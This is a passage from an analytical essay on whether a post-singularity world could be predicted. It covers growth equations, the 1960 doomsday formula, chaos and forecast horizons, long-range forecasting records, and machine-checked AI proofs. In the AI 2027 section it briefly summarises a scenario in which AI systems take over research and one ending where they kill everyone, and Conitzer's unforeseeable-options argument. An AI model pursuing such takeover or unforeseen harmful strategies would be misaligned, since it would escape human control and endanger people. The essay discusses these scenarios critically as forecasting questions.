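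He also admitted that limits of this kind are perhaps not very interesting, and that he wasn't sure whether people could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop. For example, knowing the speed of light is very little help in predicting what schools will be like in a posthuman world.

### Options nobody has thought of

In 1998 Yudkowsky, then a teenager, was much more pessimistic about prediction than he would be ten years later. He argued in Hanson's exchange that people imagine the future by taking the present and changing a few things. They assume there will still be families, money and quarrels because there always have been. Yudkowsky traced these familiar facts to evolution, the physics of everyday objects and competition between mortal beings. He thought "none of these principles survive". Superintelligent design would replace evolution, for example,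 and minds that could rearrange matter as they liked would have no reason to leave it as ordinary objects. When he considered what life would be like after the singularity, he answered "Mu", a word from Zen Buddhism that rejects the question.

Yudkowsky proposed that anyone who disagreed should be able to program their argument into an AI that started with no human assumptions. Most predictions about daily life would fail this test. A person who expects that there will still be weddings, for example, is assuming a lot about human nature. But Bostrom's argument about space does quite well, since it needs little more than the idea that having more material helps with most goals. Yudkowsky was arguing against predicting by habit, and he used other methods to make his own predictions, including that the Earth and the Sun would be turned into computing elements.

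By 2008 he was studying these other ways professionally. In *Belief in Intelligence* he described his work as finding the exact form of the abstract knowledge that lets people predict a result without knowing the actions that lead to it. Arbital's article on Vingean uncertainty likewise rejects the claim that people are "epistemically helpless" about minds smarter than their own.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a newer reason for pessimism. He argued that a superintelligence would probably have options that people could never have imagined, and that human concepts would fit these options awkwardly at best. He could not give an example, because any option he could describe would be one that a human had thought of. So he wrote a series of imaginary memoirs by humans whom ants had somehow put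 to work.

In one memoir, the humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they set up enormous anteater farms, drop the animals next to ant colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats a large number of ants first, which makes the humans sad. The ants could not have predicted this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, since they have no concept of a farm. Conitzer contrasted this with the usual stories about AI going wrong, in which people can blame themselves for not foreseeing the problem.

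The anteater farms are a serious problem for the airport argument. An ant that knew the humans' goal and abilities might have predicted a world with hardly any anteaters, but there were more than ever. The ant could still have been right that the humans would kill a great many anteaters. If we know an agent's goal, we may be able to predict that the agent will achieve it, but we can predict much less about what else will happen along the way, including, in this case, whether the ants would be safe.

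People are better placed than the ants, because they do have the concept. In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi paid residents for every rat's tail they brought in. Officials soon noticed live rats without tails and discovered that some people were breeding rats. They had not expected this, but they understood it immediately, and people who design rewards have had the example to learn from ever since. It shows that failing to foresee an option is no evidence that one could never have understood it. It doesn't answer Conitzer, who worries about cases in which people lack the concept and cannot acquire it.

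Conitzer considered the objection that intelligence may not be able to go much beyond the human level. He found it implausible that humans were already near the top, since they appeared so recently. He had more sympathy for the idea that language and culture, with some help from AI, could extend human understanding indefinitely. But that would require humans to be able to learn everything important, and he didn't see how anyone could be confident of this. He suggested quantum physics as a sign that they can't, because physicists still have no good intuitive understanding of it after a century.

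Quantum physics is a problem for the argument that people couldn't predict a posthuman world. Physicists disagree about what the theory means, but they have used it to calculate how strongly an electron responds to a magnetic field, and their answer agrees with experiment to about one part in a trillion. However, they had the equations and could repeat the experiments as often as they needed. People trying to predict a posthuman society might have only one chance to observe it, and it is unclear what equations would describe it.

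### Whether there would be any point in steering

One can turn Bostrom's practical objection to total unpredictability into an argument against the unknowability claim. If the claim were true, we would have no reason to try to steer the singularity towards a good result. We do have a reason, so the claim is false.

Bostrom's objection is logically valid, but it does not refute total unpredictability, because it assumes that there is a reason to steer. Believing this because the alternative is too depressing is wishful thinking. A sailor whose rudder has broken off has no reason to turn the wheel, and the sailor's disappointment is not evidence that the rudder is still there. If there is evidence that some choices made today would lead to better results than others, that evidence already counts against total unpredictability, and the objection adds nothing to it.

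Believing that the consequences of a smarter mind are totally unpredictable means giving up a lot, and a believer would have to be very sure before giving up on steering. Suppose a woman is 99% sure. If she is right, her efforts have no foreseeable effect, good or bad. If she is wrong, they might bring some benefit. Her expected benefit is a hundredth of what it would be if prediction were possible, so she should still try if the benefit in that case would be worth more than a hundred times the effort. That isn't a high bar when the future of humanity is involved. She would still need some idea of which way to steer, and for that she would have to rely on the best predictions available in the case where she is wrong.

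Yampolskiy joked in his acknowledgments that nobody can predict how his paper will affect superintelligent machines. If he had meant that as a general principle, he would have had little reason to write a paper about AI safety. He concluded that no AI will ever be completely safe, but that people can build safer ones because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

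## How far growth equations and forecasts reach

Predictions from physics or from a mind's motives rarely include a date. People usually get one by fitting a curve to past growth and extending it. Some of these curves become infinite on a particular day, which can make a singularity look like a mathematical result rather than an analogy with goldfish.

### How an equation becomes infinite

Money in a savings account grows exponentially. Each year's interest is a fixed share of the balance, so the balance doubles at regular intervals. It becomes enormous eventually, but it is finite on every date. A quantity can become infinite in a limited time only if its percentage rate of growth also rises as it gets larger. The simplest equation of this kind is

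d*x*/d*t* = *kx*²

where *x* is the quantity, *t* is time and *k* is a positive constant. The solution is easiest to see by looking at 1/*x*, which falls by the same amount, *k*, every year. A number that falls steadily must reach zero. If it does so at time *T*, then 1/*x* = *k*(*T* − *t*), and therefore

*x* = 1/(*k*(*T* − *t*))

Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. The quantity doubles whenever the time left until *T* halves. If a town grew this way and had 1,000 people 64 years before *T*, it would have 2,000 with 32 years left, 4,000 with 16 years left and 64,000 with one year left. Its population would double infinitely many times within the 64 years. The formula has no value at *T* and gives a population of minus 64,000 a year later, so it describes nothing after *T*.

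### The doomsday formula

In November 1960, *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", in which Heinz von Foerster of the University of Illinois and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot argued that human populations grow differently from those of other animals. Fruit flies in a bottle multiply more slowly as the bottle gets crowded. But people can communicate and work together, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. If the growth rate per person rises in proportion to the number of people, the population follows the equation above.

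The three researchers fitted a slightly more general version to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years. Their result was

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The exponent came from the data and is very close to 1. The year 2026.87, which has a margin of error of five and a half years, corresponds to 13 November 2026. The exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke.

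The table compares the formula with the World Bank's estimates, as listed in FRED's *Population, Total for World*. All figures are for mid-year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

The formula's figure for 1960 was about 7% too low, which was also its typical error for earlier centuries. Over the next three decades, the real population was above the formula's curve. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes the economist Javier Birchenall's essay on the paper. Birchenall found that the formula did consistently better than ordinary demographic projections, which were too low in the 1960s and 1970s. Population fell below the curve from about 1993. For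 the start of 2026, the formula gives 205 billion people, around 25 times the real number. On the Friday for which the formula predicted an infinite population, researchers held a conference in Vienna about the end of the world, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026).

The formula could not have stayed accurate until the end. For the start of 2026, it gives population growth of 114% a year, which would require more than two births a year for every woman and girl alive. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev explained in the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung that biology limits how many children people can have (*Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, "Why the world will not end on 13 November 2026 after all"). Growth had sped up mainly because fewer children were dying, and child mortality could not fall much further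 once it was low.

People also began to want fewer children. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the early 1960s, just after the paper came out, and is now about 0.9%. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said of von Foerster, "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." Von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended roughly halving the birth rate. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

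### What the infinity meant

The infinity in 2026 showed that the model would fail by then at the latest, but it gave no information about what would happen instead. Physicists have long read infinities this way. In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (2017), the astrophysicist Piet Hut gives the atom as an example. When physicists first pictured electrons circling a nucleus as planets circle the sun, their equations implied that every electron would crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, and that the attraction between them would become infinitely strong. Since atoms don't collapse, physicists concluded that the picture was wrong, and over a few decades they replaced it with quantum theory.

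Hut criticized predictions of a technological singularity and objected to people extending exponential trends too far. But an exponential trend, such as the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, does not become infinite on any date. Anyone who predicts a singularity from such a trend must also assume something else, such as that machines will be smarter than people once they have a certain amount of computing power.

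The date when a fitted growth curve reaches infinity is unreliable, even as a warning that the trend will end. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted both population and economic output in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001). They got a singularity around 2052, give or take ten years, and interpreted it as a transition to a new kind of behaviour. The physicist Victor Yakovenko used data up to 2023 in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) and got 2030.

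Yakovenko plotted 1 divided by the population, which turns hyperbolic growth into a straight line heading for zero. The points follow such a line from about 1800 to 2000. Before 1700, population followed a slower curve that would not have reached infinity until 3130. Yakovenko attributed the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Von Foerster and his colleagues had calculated that Elizabeth I of England could have used their equation to predict doomsday to within 110 years. On Yakovenko's figures, someone who fitted the data available in 1700 would have been wrong by about 1,100 years.

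After 2000 the points bend away from the line. Yakovenko therefore replaced the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. That forecast also did badly. FRED lists 8.22 billion for mid-2025, with about 75 million more each year, so the population probably passed the predicted peak within a few months. According to Nautilus, the United Nations expects around 10 billion by 2100.

It is hard to tell from past data when such a curve will bend. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, another contributor to Hanson's 1998 exchange, remarked that a simple term for resistance can remove any singularity. One way to add resistance is

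d*x*/d*t* = *kx*²(1 − *x*/*M*)

where *M* is a maximum. While *x* is below 1% of *M*, the new factor changes the growth rate by less than 1%, and no realistic set of population estimates could detect the difference. Later, the growth slows and *x* levels off at *M*. Someone who has only the early data cannot distinguish a curve that explodes from one that levels off.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's curve from a different growth equation, using a simplification that is accurate only while the population is well below a certain scale. Near the singularity the population is far above that scale, so the derivation fails there. Using the full equation would not correct the forecast, because it grows even faster. Parents' decisions, which none of these growth equations included, kept the real population from following the curve.

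Alexander Chislenko suggested in Hanson's exchange that people tend to notice a trend just before it peaks. He wrote that they had watched population and then energy consumption, and the growth of both had slowed. Next came expansion into space, but people turned to computer memory and speed before that expansion had time to slow. He recalled working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. But earlier slowdowns do not prove that the next trend will slow before it matters. Ediev thought that the doomsday formula might have captured a real feedback, in which more people produced more knowledge, which kept more people alive. If so, the feedback lasted for centuries and changed the world a great deal without population ever approaching infinity.

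### Whether self-improvement gets harder

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, is also a feedback loop. Hanson noted that some people imagine it as an engineer who keeps redesigning itself to be 1% smarter. They assume that each improvement is as hard as the last while the engineer gets faster at making them, which would make its intelligence infinite in a finite time.

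Suppose a machine takes ten years to double its ability, and a machine with twice the ability does the same work in half the time.

- If the next doubling is equally hard, it takes five years, the one after that takes two and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years.
- If each doubling is twice as hard as the one before, every doubling takes ten years. This is ordinary exponential growth.
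- If each doubling is four times as hard, the doublings take 10, 20 and 40 years. Ability then rises by the same amount each year, with no explosion at all.

Hanson expected improvements to get harder because people make the easy ones first. Teachers start with the most valuable ideas, and further schooling eventually adds less. Factory workers improve quickly when they start a job and then more slowly. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, but the number of transistors on a chip did not grow faster, because chips had also become harder to design. Hanson added that a one-time gain in intelligence would normally produce a one-time jump in economic output, which does not imply faster growth afterward.

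Nicholas Bloom and colleagues later estimated, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual rate had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This rising difficulty is good evidence for Hanson's premise, but it does not settle the question in his favour. Over that period, the research effort needed grew by about 7% a year, while transistor counts grew by about 35% a year. If chips had been doing the research, and had become better at it as fast as they gained transistors, their research capacity would have grown much faster than the effort required.

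Nobody knows whether AI research is more like the second of those cases or the third, or whether it will change from one to the other. Anthropic reported that its own models wrote 80% of its new code in May 2026, so machines already do part of the work. But writing code is only one step in AI research, and if the slowest step is running large experiments, faster coding may hardly shorten the whole process. AI ability would stop rising at some finite level, if only for lack of chips or electricity, but an intelligence explosion could still make machines far more capable than people before that happened.

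### Fog instead of a wall

Hanson agreed that new kinds of minds might make the future harder to see. But where Vinge had written of an opaque wall, Hanson saw only a "fog of possibilities" that thickens with distance, as it always has. A wall would block the view completely after a certain date and leave it clear before then. In a fog, things gradually get dimmer with distance, and large objects stay visible from further away than small ones.

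The theory of chaos gives the fog an exact form. In many systems a small error in the starting data grows exponentially. If the initial error is *e*₀, then after a time *t* it has become

*e*(*t*) = *e*₀e^(*λt*)

where *λ* measures how fast errors grow. A forecast is useless once the error reaches some tolerance, Δ. Solving for the time when this happens gives the prediction horizon:

*t** = (1/*λ*) ln(Δ/*e*₀)

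Because the horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error, better data extend it only a little. Halving the initial error adds only (ln 2)/*λ*, the time an error takes to double.

Suppose a forecaster knows today's temperature to within a quarter of a degree, errors double every two days, and an error of four degrees makes a forecast useless. The error reaches four degrees after four doublings, so the forecast is useful for eight days. Instruments twice as accurate would extend that to ten days. A forecast for 30 days ahead would require knowing today's temperature to within about a ten-thousandth of a degree.

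Real weather roughly follows this pattern. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Fuqing Zhang and colleagues used detailed global models to estimate that starting data ten times as accurate would extend forecasts by up to five days. Better data helps somewhat less than the formula predicts, because very small errors, such as the position of a single cloud, grow faster than large ones. Even nearly perfect data would therefore not extend forecasts much past two weeks.

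How far ahead we can predict depends on the question as well as on the data. Nobody can predict the temperature in Vienna at noon on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer there than January. Someone deciding when to hold an outdoor wedding needs only the second prediction.

The formula also shows how a singularity could shorten people's foresight without being incomprehensible, because the forecast horizon is inversely proportional to *λ*. If everything that now takes ten years took one, a forecast that now holds for ten years would hold for one. The science-fiction writers whose difficulties Vinge described may have noticed this shortening.

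For the fog to turn into a wall, the rate *λ* at which errors grow would have to increase without limit as some date *T* approached. If *λ* rose in proportion to 1/(*T* − *t*), for example, every forecast would fail before *T*, however accurate its starting data. But there is no more reason to believe in an infinite *λ* than in von Foerster's infinity. If *λ* only becomes very large, the fog remains a fog, although it may be too thick for a person planning a career to tell the difference.

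### Why societies are not like the weather

Meteorologists can estimate *λ* because the laws of the atmosphere stay the same and they can compare their forecasts with the weather every day. Nobody has equations like that for a society, and there is only one run of history to compare forecasts with. Societies also produce things that were not in the starting data. Websites, for example, did not exist in 1900, so a forecaster then had no measurement of them whose error could grow.

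People also react to forecasts, unlike clouds. Hindustan Times gives the examples of acid rain and the ozone layer, where alarming predictions led governments to cut pollution and so helped prevent the predicted damage. A warning can also encourage what it warns against. Some attendees at the Vienna conference feared that frightening statements about the power of AI were attracting more investment in it.

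In other respects societies are easier to predict than the weather, because some errors shrink or grow slowly. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000. It was actually 6.16 billion, so the forecast was only 3% too high after 20 years, compared with 14% for the doomsday formula after 40. Demographers have an advantage because most of the people who will be alive in 20 years have already been born.

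### How well long forecasts have done

Forecasts made ten or more years ahead are hard to grade. Open Philanthropy found that many old ones are too vague to judge right or wrong, and that the data needed to check others are missing or no longer collected.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided vague forecasts by asking experts for probabilities of clearly defined events. Between 1984 and 2003 he collected roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 people, including professors, journalists and government officials, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average the experts did only slightly better than chance, and usually worse than a simple rule that extended existing trends. They did especially badly on questions three to five years ahead. Taken alone, these results would suggest that forecasting the politics of a posthuman world is hopeless, since experts can barely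 forecast politics a few years ahead.

A later study, *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), examined an easier task, forecasting things that rarely change. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters gave probabilities for which countries would have nuclear weapons and where borders would run over periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy also fell faster for borders as the forecast period lengthened.

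This supports Hanson's picture, because predictability declined at different speeds for different questions instead of vanishing on one date. The support is limited because, when change is rare, a person who always predicts no change will usually be right, and a few events can decide which forecasters look skilled. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022. Evidence from slow-moving subjects is also a weak guide to the world after a singularity, which would change quickly.

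### Forecasts of the singularity itself

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. In his 1993 essay, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, so he was right about the early limit, and the late limit is still four years away.

Vinge opened the same essay with a bolder forecast, that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. That forecast has the fault that Open Philanthropy described, because nobody can say exactly what would count as having the means. By the end of 2026 AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics, but it was not yet a superintelligence. Vinge's forecasts have aged better than most from 1993. But they concern when machines would surpass people, so their success would not show whether he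 was right that people could not know what came next.

More recent forecasters have had trouble with much shorter periods. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, asked how likely an AI was to win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave it an average probability of 2.3%, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

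*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published this scenario in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It describes, a few months at a time, how AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon become superintelligent. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and that he now expected something like it around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Early in 2026 his organization, the AI Futures Project, compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with actual events. Progress on the measures it could quantify had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, though most of the other predictions were on schedule. If everything continued at 65%, events that the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen in the spring of 2029.

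An error of that size is not bad for a forecast about a fast-moving technology. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote that their forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, because until then they could extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, they expected AI to speed up AI research so much that extending the trends would no longer work.

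This is quite close to what Vinge predicted. The forecasters' methods begin to fail when machines start to drive progress, and they fail within a year or two of the present instead of a few decades ahead. Kokotajlo and his colleagues continued past that point with less confidence and wrote two endings. In one, the AI systems eventually kill everyone. In the other, people keep control of them and prosper, although a small group holds most of the power. The endings diverge when a committee has to decide whether to slow down, and trends in computing power don't help predict how its members will vote.

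## What help from tools and AI changes

The members of that committee would have computers, colleagues and AI advisers to help them decide, and so would anyone else trying to understand a posthuman world. The comparisons with animals leave out this kind of help, since a goldfish in a lawyer's office can't ask anyone what a contract is. If the unknowability claim holds only for unaided understanding, it could be true and still matter very little.

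Help can do different things for a person, and only one kind, enhancement, changes the brain. Suppose a posthuman gives a town the design for a new kind of bridge. A machine could check the design, so the residents would know that the bridge will stand but not why. It could compress the design from ten thousand pages to fifty. It could teach a local engineer the ideas behind the design until she could design a similar bridge herself. Or somebody could enhance the engineer so that she found the original ten thousand pages easy.

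### A rat with a collar

Cognitive closure is the idea that a mind may be unable to form certain concepts. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), by the philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry, argues that people who believe in it confuse failing to find a theory intuitive with failing to have a correct one. Nobody can picture a space with four dimensions, but a student can calculate the distance between two points in it by adding one more term to the usual formula. Vlerick and Boudry thought Colin McGinn had shown at most that people would never find the explanation of consciousness intuitive. People might still be able to write it down and test it.

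In *The End of Science?* (2020), written with the physicist Taner Edis, they argued further that tools can take people past the limits of the unaided brain. Writing extends people's memory, mathematics lets them reason about things they can't picture, and they can combine such tools and keep inventing more. The three therefore asked anyone who calls a problem permanently beyond humans to show that no possible combination of tools would help.

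Failing to meet that demand proves little, because nobody could meet it even for a problem that really was beyond humans. Even an endless supply of tools might leave some things out, just as the infinite set of even numbers leaves out 7.

Tools can also let someone succeed at a task without understanding it. Noam Chomsky's rat can't learn to turn right at every prime-numbered junction. But if it wore a collar that beeped at those junctions, it could soon learn to turn right at the beep. It would then run the maze perfectly without understanding prime numbers.

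A physicist who uses the equations of quantum mechanics is much better off than this rat, because she can apply them to a new experiment, notice a mistake and teach them to someone else. But a person who asks a machine a question and gets only the answer is quite like the rat with the collar. Vlerick and Boudry's argument works best for tools that leave much of the thinking to the person.

### What groups understand and what they merely run

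Other people are also a kind of tool. Hanson responded to the limits of individuals by arguing that groups already understand things that no member does. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians proved it in pieces over several decades, in more than 10,000 pages of journal articles. Hardly anyone has mastered the whole proof, but each part had someone who understood it and could answer questions about it. This sort of understanding can be lost. As the experts grew old, a few began writing a shorter version of the proof, partly so that the knowledge would not die with them.

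A group can also run a system that nobody understands. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Each trading firm knew what its own programs did, but nobody knew how all the programs would behave together. Regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation, and economists disputed it.

Hanson suggested in 1998 that the typical "individual" in a future society might be simpler than a human. If so, humans would be better placed than most members of that society to understand it. But a system made of simple parts can still be hard to understand. The trading programs of 2010 were far simpler than the people who owned them, yet the programs' combined behavior baffled their owners.

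Some people who build AI already describe their work as supervising things they do not follow in detail. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 458* that people at Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded, were moving into a "verification layer" above a growing number of AI agents. They spent more time checking the agents' output and building instruments to see what the agents were doing. They were also working out how to show how much of a document Claude, the company's AI model, had written and how much a human endorsed.

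Clark was enthusiastic about how AI helped his own understanding, and compared it to a telescope. He had an AI system read several hundred research papers and draw 20 graphs of progress in the field, which would have taken him weeks. Some of the graphs led him to papers he had never seen, which he then read. However, he had been summarizing such papers for ten years and knew which measurements to distrust. A beginner would have had to take the graphs on trust. If people stop doing the work that makes them experts, fewer of them will be able to use AI as he did.

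### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is a good test of what checking and compressing can do. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof that he had found with Claude, but only as code in the proof-checking language Lean. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its length as 17,374,215 lines. At ten seconds a line, reading 17 million lines would take a person about 47,000 hours, or more than twenty years of full-time work.

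Computers checked the proof much faster. Lean relies on a small program called a kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from a few basic rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the proof through several checkers. One accepted it after about 28 minutes and another after just over three minutes. The day after Alpöge's announcement, the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared the proof correct.

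A checker can't determine whether the theorem it has verified is the one people care about. Sutherland therefore confirmed that Alpöge's files proved the standard statement of the hypothesis and assumed nothing beyond Lean's three usual axioms. That statement is only a few lines long, so people can read it themselves.

Nobody had to trust Claude or follow its reasoning. People could rely on a posthuman's answer in the same way if they could state their question exactly and check the answer by machine. That works for a theorem, but not for advice on how to run a country. It also leaves them in the rat's position, because they learn only whether the answer is correct.

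Compressing a proof is more useful for understanding it. Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the final theorem never used, but according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, that would have removed only about 8%. Then, on November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Sernau said that he expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for steps to simplify, and packed everything up again. Some parts needed completely new arguments. Claude wrote all the code under the researchers' direction.

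At ten seconds a line, the short version takes about 211 hours to read, or five to six weeks of full-time work. The contrast with 47,000 hours is a little misleading, because the first version was longer than it needed to be. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge admitted most of the code was probably unnecessary.

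Length is also a poor measure of difficulty. Sernau's team released another version at the same time, which is about 300,000 lines long according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Reading it at the same speed would take around 833 hours, but the team wrote it to be readable, so it is probably the better one to start with. The "de Bruijn factor" is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). A large factor often means that the code spells out things a mathematician would skip. ITHome reports that the final argument made up only 6.6% of the code in Alpöge's version, and the rest built the tools it needed.

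### What mathematicians understand so far

Mathematicians now understand the outline of the proof much better than its details. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a 15-step explanation of the basic argument by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large.

For example, a whole number divisible by 2²⁰ is either zero or more than a million away from zero. If we can also show that it is less than a million away from zero, it must be zero, and we have learned its exact value without calculating it.

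Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov, who used a similar trick to settle a simpler relative of the hypothesis. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, and a zero repeated ten times counts as ten. If we can build such a polynomial with a tenfold zero at every solution of some equation, the equation has at most ten solutions. Stepanov needed calculus to produce the repeated zeros, but calculus doesn't work on whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced the calculus with a series of transformations, each applied to the result of the one before, and that Claude determined how many the argument required.

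An interested person can follow this much in a few minutes, but following it is far from understanding the proof. Alpöge himself wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. His account of them relied on a machine-written summary, and he warned that it "might make zero sense". Rubinstein's longer account had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still lacked several steps. Others have published versions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but AI wrote much of them and nobody has reviewed them in full.

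International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medalist, who was "super excited" about the proof. He was a little disappointed, though, that an AI had produced it, and pointed out that nobody yet understood all of it. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told WIRED Japan, in *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, that knowing a proof exists is different from understanding it, and that people who understood this one could build on it and make new conjectures. He thought mathematicians working together could reduce it to fewer than 10,000 readable pages, and perhaps fewer than 1,000.

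Mathematicians have had only two weeks with Alpöge's proof, so their present confusion is weak evidence that people will never understand it. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, posted in 2002 and 2003, was quite short and written by a human, but experts still took about three years to work through it. Alpöge's forecast has held up so far. He expected the argument to become massively simpler, probably at once, according to the letter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Sernau's version came out five days later.

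In October, other researchers were just as quick to post simpler proofs, within days of the news that AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A simpler proof is usually a sign of understanding, because whoever finds one has worked out which parts of the original are not needed. It is a weaker sign when a machine does the simplifying. Saha's idea that understanding lets people build on a result has the same difficulty. On November 29, Axiom Math, which develops AI for mathematics, extended the method behind the Riemann proof to a wider family of functions before any human fully understood the original proof.

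### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Teaching changes what a person can do without the machine. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people ideas found only in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself and plays far better than any human.

The researchers first had to find concepts to teach. AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing many possible continuations. The researchers compared the activity inside its network along the continuation it preferred with the activity along worse ones, and looked for the simplest pattern that separated them. They treated each such pattern as a candidate concept.

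The researchers then tested the candidate concepts on an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in the relevant positions. If training on examples of a concept did not help this version with new positions, they dropped the concept. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games.

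Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final experiment. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
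|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black to advance a pawn to chase it away, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The benefit appears only several moves later, in one line where AlphaZero gives up its queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop. White comes out better because Black's pawn has advanced, and would otherwise be losing.

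The study included only four grandmasters, and no comparison group studied other positions from AlphaZero's games. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, although players this good look for strange moves anyway. The researchers also taught only concepts that a machine student had already learned, so the experiment can't show that all of AlphaZero's knowledge is within people's reach. The 97.6% doesn't measure how much is beyond them either, because many of the excluded concepts were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position.

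The grandmasters seem to have learned something that nobody could put into words. Schut and colleagues tried to describe one concept, but admitted that it was not clear what its examples had in common. People learn a lot this way. A three-year-old can recognize a dog without being able to say what makes it one. Teaching can therefore work where explanation fails, but the learner may gain a skill without understanding why it works.

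Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied many more players in Go, analyzing more than 5.8 million moves by professionals for *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023). After AI programs overtook people in 2016, the professionals made better decisions and more often played moves that nobody had tried before. Unlike Schut's team, Shin's team could not control what the players studied, so it could not isolate particular ideas that they had learned from AI.

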